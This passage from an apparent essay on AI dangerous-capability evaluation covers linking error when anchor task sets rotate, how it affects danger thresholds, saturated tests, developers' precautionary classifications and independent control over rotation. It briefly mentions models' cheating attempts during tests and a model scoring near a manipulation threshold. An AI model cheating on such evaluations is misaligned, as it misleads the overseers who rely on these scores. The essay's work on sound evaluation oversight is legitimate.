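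Evaluators could deal with the second problem by keeping the draws for the links. In each draw, they would pick a plausible value for every shift and slope, convert the newest results to the oldest scale, and record the comparison of interest. The spread of these comparisons over a few thousand draws includes the accumulated error. If neighbouring links share tasks or models, evaluators should draw their values jointly so that their errors can cancel or reinforce each other as they would in reality.

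These draws include steady drift only if the analyst adds it, for example by picking one drift value per draw and applying it to every link. If these values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 logits, the standard error of the nine-link chain rises from 0.375 to 0.59.

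## Which comparisons and danger thresholds survive rotation

An error in a link shifts the scores of all models tested on the new anchor set by the same amount. This doesn't affect a comparison between two of those models, but it can change the result if only one of the models compared took the new set.

### Comparing developers, years and countries

Suppose evaluators estimate a shift of 2.0 logits between two anchor sets, but the true shift is 1.7. Model A has an ability of 0.5 on the new scale, so the evaluators place it at 2.5 on the old one when it should be at 2.2.

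| Comparison | With the estimated shift | With the true shift |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, which both took the new set (B scored 1.5 on it) | B leads by 1.0 | B leads by 1.0 |
| A and its predecessor, which scored 1.0 on the old set | gain of 1.5 | gain of 1.2 |
| A and C, which scored 2.3 on the old set the same day | A leads by 0.2 | C leads by 0.1 |

When developers use the same anchor set, the error cancels and evaluators don't need the link. But any bias from one developer's training on similar tasks remains.

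The whole error affects trends over time. It also affects comparisons between two developers, or two countries' safety institutes, that change task sets on different dates. Even if they test their models on the same day, the scores still need a link between the two sets.

Linking error again affects comparisons of averages more than comparisons of single models. Suppose each model's standard error is 0.3 logits and the linking error is 0.25. The linking error then raises the standard error of the difference between two models from 0.42 to 0.49, and that of the difference between two institutes' averages of ten models each from 0.13 to 0.28.

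Evaluators can often avoid the problem by comparing the models only on the anchors that both versions contain. With staggered retirement, neighbouring versions share fifteen of twenty anchors. Using only those fifteen requires no link, but raises the standard error by about 15% if all the anchors are equally informative. After four changes the versions share no anchors, so developers shouldn't fall far behind the schedule.

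### How linking error affects a danger threshold

Comparing a model that took the new set with a danger threshold from the old scale involves the full linking error, just as comparing it with a model that took only the old set does. Suppose the threshold is 3.0 logits and the model's ability is estimated at 2.6 with a standard error of 0.3. If the errors are normally distributed and the evaluators had no prior reason to favour any particular ability, the chance that the model exceeds the threshold is about 9%. Adding a linking error of 0.25 raises the total standard error to √(0.3² + 0.25²) = 0.39 and the chance to about 15%.

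| Uncertainty included | Total standard error | Chance of exceeding 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own results only | 0.30 | 9% |
| Plus a linking error of 0.25 | 0.39 | 15% |
| Plus nine links with random errors (0.375) | 0.48 | 20% |
| Plus nine links with possible steady drift (0.59) | 0.66 | 27% |

The estimate is 2.6 in every row. A report that gave only this number, or left out the linking error, would make the model look safer than the evidence justifies.

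For a model estimated at 3.4, the linking error instead lowers the chance from 91% to 85%. Even the standard error of 0.3 is optimistic for a small anchor set, because reaching it takes at least 44 anchors.

### How the costs of mistakes set the margin

Whether a 15% chance is high enough to act on depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If evaluators miss a danger, a developer releases a hazardous model without adequate safeguards. If they raise a false alarm, a developer delays or restricts a model unnecessarily, and people may take the next warning less seriously.

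Let M be the cost of a missed danger, F the cost of a false alarm and p the chance that the model is above the threshold. Acting has the lower expected cost if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, evaluators should require safeguards once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 10%. In the example, they would let the model pass at 9% and require safeguards at 15%, so the linking error changes the decision.

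The rule can also be written as a margin below the threshold:

| Cost of a missed danger relative to a false alarm | Act if the chance exceeds | Lowest estimate that triggers action, without linking error | With linking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 times | 20% | 2.75 | 2.67 |
| 9 times | 10% | 2.62 | 2.50 |
| 99 times | 1% | 2.30 | 2.09 |

Nobody knows precisely how bad each kind of error would be, and danger doesn't increase suddenly at exactly 3.0 logits. The calculation is still useful because it requires people to state how much worse they think a missed danger would be than a false alarm. They should agree on that ratio before they see the results, or they may choose one that gives the answer they want.

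The extra margin also moves the trigger date only slightly when models improve fast. With a ratio of nine, the linking error lowers the trigger by about 0.12 logits. If the leading models gain 3 logits a year, they reach the trigger about two weeks earlier.

### Carrying a threshold forward or setting a new one

With a shift of 2.0 logits, evaluators can convert the threshold of 3.0 on the old scale to 1.0 on the new one. Developers then know that changing the tasks hasn't made the standard stricter or more lenient.

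The objection to carrying a threshold forward is that every error in the chain of links affects it, and the reasons for choosing it may no longer hold. If uniform drift has made new models look 0.45 logits stronger than they are, a carried threshold will cause false alarms. Even with perfect links, 3.0 logits may no longer mark the point of danger if defenders now repair software flaws much faster or attackers have better tools.

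Alternatively, experts can set a threshold from scratch. Exam boards sometimes do this by asking experts to imagine a candidate who only just meets the standard and estimate the candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. Here the experts would imagine a model that is only just dangerous. If all the new anchors have a difficulty of 0 and the experts expect such a model to solve 73% of them, the threshold is 1.0 on the new scale.

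A new threshold avoids the chain, but the experts' idea of danger may shift unnoticed. People who work with powerful models every day may come to see the models' abilities as normal. A panel may also be reluctant to choose a threshold that an important model has already passed. The panel should therefore choose the threshold without knowing how current models score.

Developers already revise the thresholds they state in words. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the first change but objected that the second covers only a model's ability to replace scarce human experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon. A more precise definition may well be an improvement, but outsiders can't compare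 results under the old and new definitions unless the developer applies both to the same model.

Evaluators could use both methods and compare the results. Suppose the carried threshold is 1.0 with a linking error of 0.25, and nine experts independently set thresholds that average 0.4. If the standard deviation between experts is 0.6, their average has a standard error of 0.2. The gap between the carried threshold and the experts' average, also 0.6, is nearly twice its standard error of 0.32, which is enough to justify an investigation. In the meantime, using the lower threshold would be the cautious choice.

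Keeping a frozen model whose ability was close to the original threshold would also help. Running it on the new anchors shows directly where the old threshold falls, and its transcripts give the experts something more concrete to work from than an imaginary model.

### Why a saturated block can't rule danger out

To rule out a dangerous ability, evaluators need an upper bound, but a perfect score on twenty anchors of difficulty 0 gives only a lower bound of about 1.8 logits. The model's ability might be 2.5 logits, which is below the threshold of 3.0, or it might be 6. The result is therefore a warning that the model may have crossed the threshold, but not proof.

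A model exactly at 3.0 would fail one of these easy anchors on average, and four or more about 1% of the time. An evaluator would therefore need at least four failures to conclude with 95% confidence that a model is below the threshold.

Twenty anchors with a difficulty of 3.0 would be much more useful. A model at the threshold would solve ten on average. Solving five or fewer would rule out, with 95% confidence, that a model had crossed the threshold, and solving fifteen or more would be equally strong evidence that it had. Evaluators should therefore choose some anchors close to the threshold, even if those anchors are less informative about the leading models.

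Many of the tests developers use are easier than the dangerous tasks they are meant to screen for. A model that fails them almost certainly lacks the dangerous skill, but if it passes, the developer needs other evidence to determine whether it has the skill.

### Precautionary classifications

When tests can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, a developer can apply the stricter safeguards as a precaution. This differs from a measured crossing, in which the developer concludes that the model has the capability.

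In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, as a precaution. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 explained that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would give significant help with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

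Anthropic (2026) described its revised safety policy in February 2026. It said that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also had ambiguous results, and the company noted that more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

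Taking precautions solved Anthropic's immediate problem, but the company found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for getting others to act. Shared anchor tasks near the danger threshold could help, because they would give several developers comparable evidence of how close their models are to it.

OpenAI used similarly cautious wording in its July 2026 system card for the GPT-5.6 models, writing that it was "treating" them as High capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It ruled out the next level, Critical, in cybersecurity because the models couldn't carry out attacks from start to finish against hardened targets without help. This failure is more convincing evidence than a high score on an easy test because the task was close to the dangerous skill.

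In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model met the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach the High threshold, and also during development for those that reach Critical.

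Google seems to have reached the same limit in its tests. Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google could not rule out various danger thresholds in its safety summary for that model.

### Decisions based on judgement

A developer can also decide that a model is below the threshold even though it has passed the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes such a case, in which the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic could easily rule this out for a model that scored below certain benchmark levels, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

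None of the 16 thought that the model could fully replace such a researcher with current or near-future tools, but some thought it might with sufficiently powerful ones. In one of the automated tests, an experimental set of tools more than doubled the model's performance. Anthropic therefore prepared the risk report that its policy requires when a model crosses the threshold, even though it had concluded that this model had not.

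In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged the published evidence inadequate to establish this. METR relied partly on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also cited research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

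Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. On one of them, Cybench, it solved nearly every task when allowed thirty attempts. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cybersecurity, so saturation didn't trigger a fixed response. Anthropic said it would prioritise harder tests and better monitoring.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 presents a more debatable case. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Saturation is a weaker reason for doubt than the simulated targets, because it mainly hides how far above the range a model might be.

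Developers also compare a new model with its predecessor. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in biology and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the threshold for novel weapons. Such a comparison is reasonable for one step, but a series of them has the same problem as a chain of links. If each of five successive models is 0.3 logits stronger than the last, every step looks modest, but the total gain is 1.5 logits.

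Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a similar complaint about a later model. Graders estimated that the work experts did with Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. He agrees that the model was probably still below the threshold, but asks what number would have been high enough to cross it.

A developer and an outside reviewer can also read the evidence differently. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning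 threshold.

Evaluators would rely less on judgement if each higher danger level had its own, harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate groups of tests for High and Critical biological capabilities in its table of contents. If models saturate the High tests, the Critical ones can still be informative.

### What a published result should contain

Outsiders need more than an ability estimate to judge whether a model is near a threshold. Costa treats a benchmark result as depending on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent setup, the computing budget, the grader and the date. A shared anchor scale adds the link and the threshold. An entry for the example above might look like this:

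| Information | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Model | exact version, safeguards switched off |
| Anchor set | version 2, 50 tasks in 12 families |
| Overlap with version 1 | 30 tasks in 9 families, plus six models that took both sets |
| Ability on the version 1 scale | 2.6, standard error 0.30 before linking |
| Link | shift of 2.0, linking error 0.25 |
| Threshold | 3.0, carried forward from version 1 |
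| Test conditions | tools, time and token limits, number of attempts, grader version, who ran the test |
| Anchors solved | total and number per topic |
| Excluded results | number of broken tasks, refusals and cheating attempts, and how each affected the score |

None of this reveals a task. Evaluators can also publish each task's difficulty and the changes between versions, which would let outsiders recalculate the link. They should give tasks new random labels in each public release, so that a developer can't easily tell which anchors will stay in use. They should also be careful when naming topics that have only one or two tasks, because a precise name could reveal what a task is about.

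*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* goes further.

This 2026 position paper calls for developers to release every task's content, test conditions, model responses and statistics. To limit the exposure of tasks, it accepts held-out tasks, access only for verified people, and release after a fixed embargo. As with retired anchors, an embargo would suit some cyber tasks better than biology ones.

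In one example, the researchers analysed 1,000 questions from a test of simple deduction, such as working out which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. The scores alone showed that the questions fell into three groups, but the researchers had to read the questions and answers to see that the groups largely matched the correct answer, such as "wolf" or "sheep". Some models apparently favoured certain animals, so the test was partly measuring something other than deduction.

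For hazardous anchors, outsiders could look for such patterns in the public statistics, and cleared inspectors could explain them. The inspectors also need to be free to say when secrecy affects their conclusions. In its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A similar rule would suit reviews of secret anchors.

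### Who should decide when to rotate

A developer that chooses when to rotate can make its model look weaker without changing any answers. Suppose it runs both the old and new sets and reports whichever gives the lower ability. If the standard errors are 0.30 and 0.39 and the errors are independent, the reported ability will be about 0.2 logits too low on average. In the threshold example, an error that size could easily determine whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

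A developer could also keep using a saturated set to avoid a clear sign of danger, or test under whichever country's version seems more favourable. If it wanted to look strong to customers, it could instead report the higher result.

Developers largely control their own danger assessments. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an internal team criticise the findings, but its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders oversees the *Preparedness Framework* and recommends safeguards. These arrangements don't show that either company has timed a test change to its advantage, but they would not be enough to stop a company from doing so with a shared anchor set.

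Outside review helps only if the reviewers are independent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions, but a reviewer of rotation decisions shouldn't need the developer's permission to publish.

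An independent body should therefore decide which anchors to retire and when. It could publish a schedule and the method for linking old and new results in advance, with a rule such as retiring anchors once the leading models solve 90% of them. During each changeover, developers would run the old and new sets and report both results. The body would need the power to replace leaked tasks early, but it should announce the reason and publish the results with and without them.

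Developers are often the first to see that their unreleased models have saturated the anchors, so they should have to report this promptly. They should also be able to point out broken tasks, but not to remove tasks on their own, because a developer could then quietly discard the ones that made its model look dangerous.

A body run jointly by the developers would have a conflict of interest, since they might all prefer a lenient threshold or a slow schedule. A government institute could favour its own country's companies. Shared control by several institutes would reduce both problems, but it could make decisions too slow for a task set that changes every four months. A fixed schedule that takes effect unless the institutes agree to change it would avoid some of that delay.

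The rules also need to specify what happens when the new anchors are late. If developers could continue as before while the old set is saturated, they would gain from the delay. Evaluators could treat any model that saturates the set as possibly above the threshold until results on harder anchors show otherwise. Developers would then have a reason to help finish the new anchors on time.
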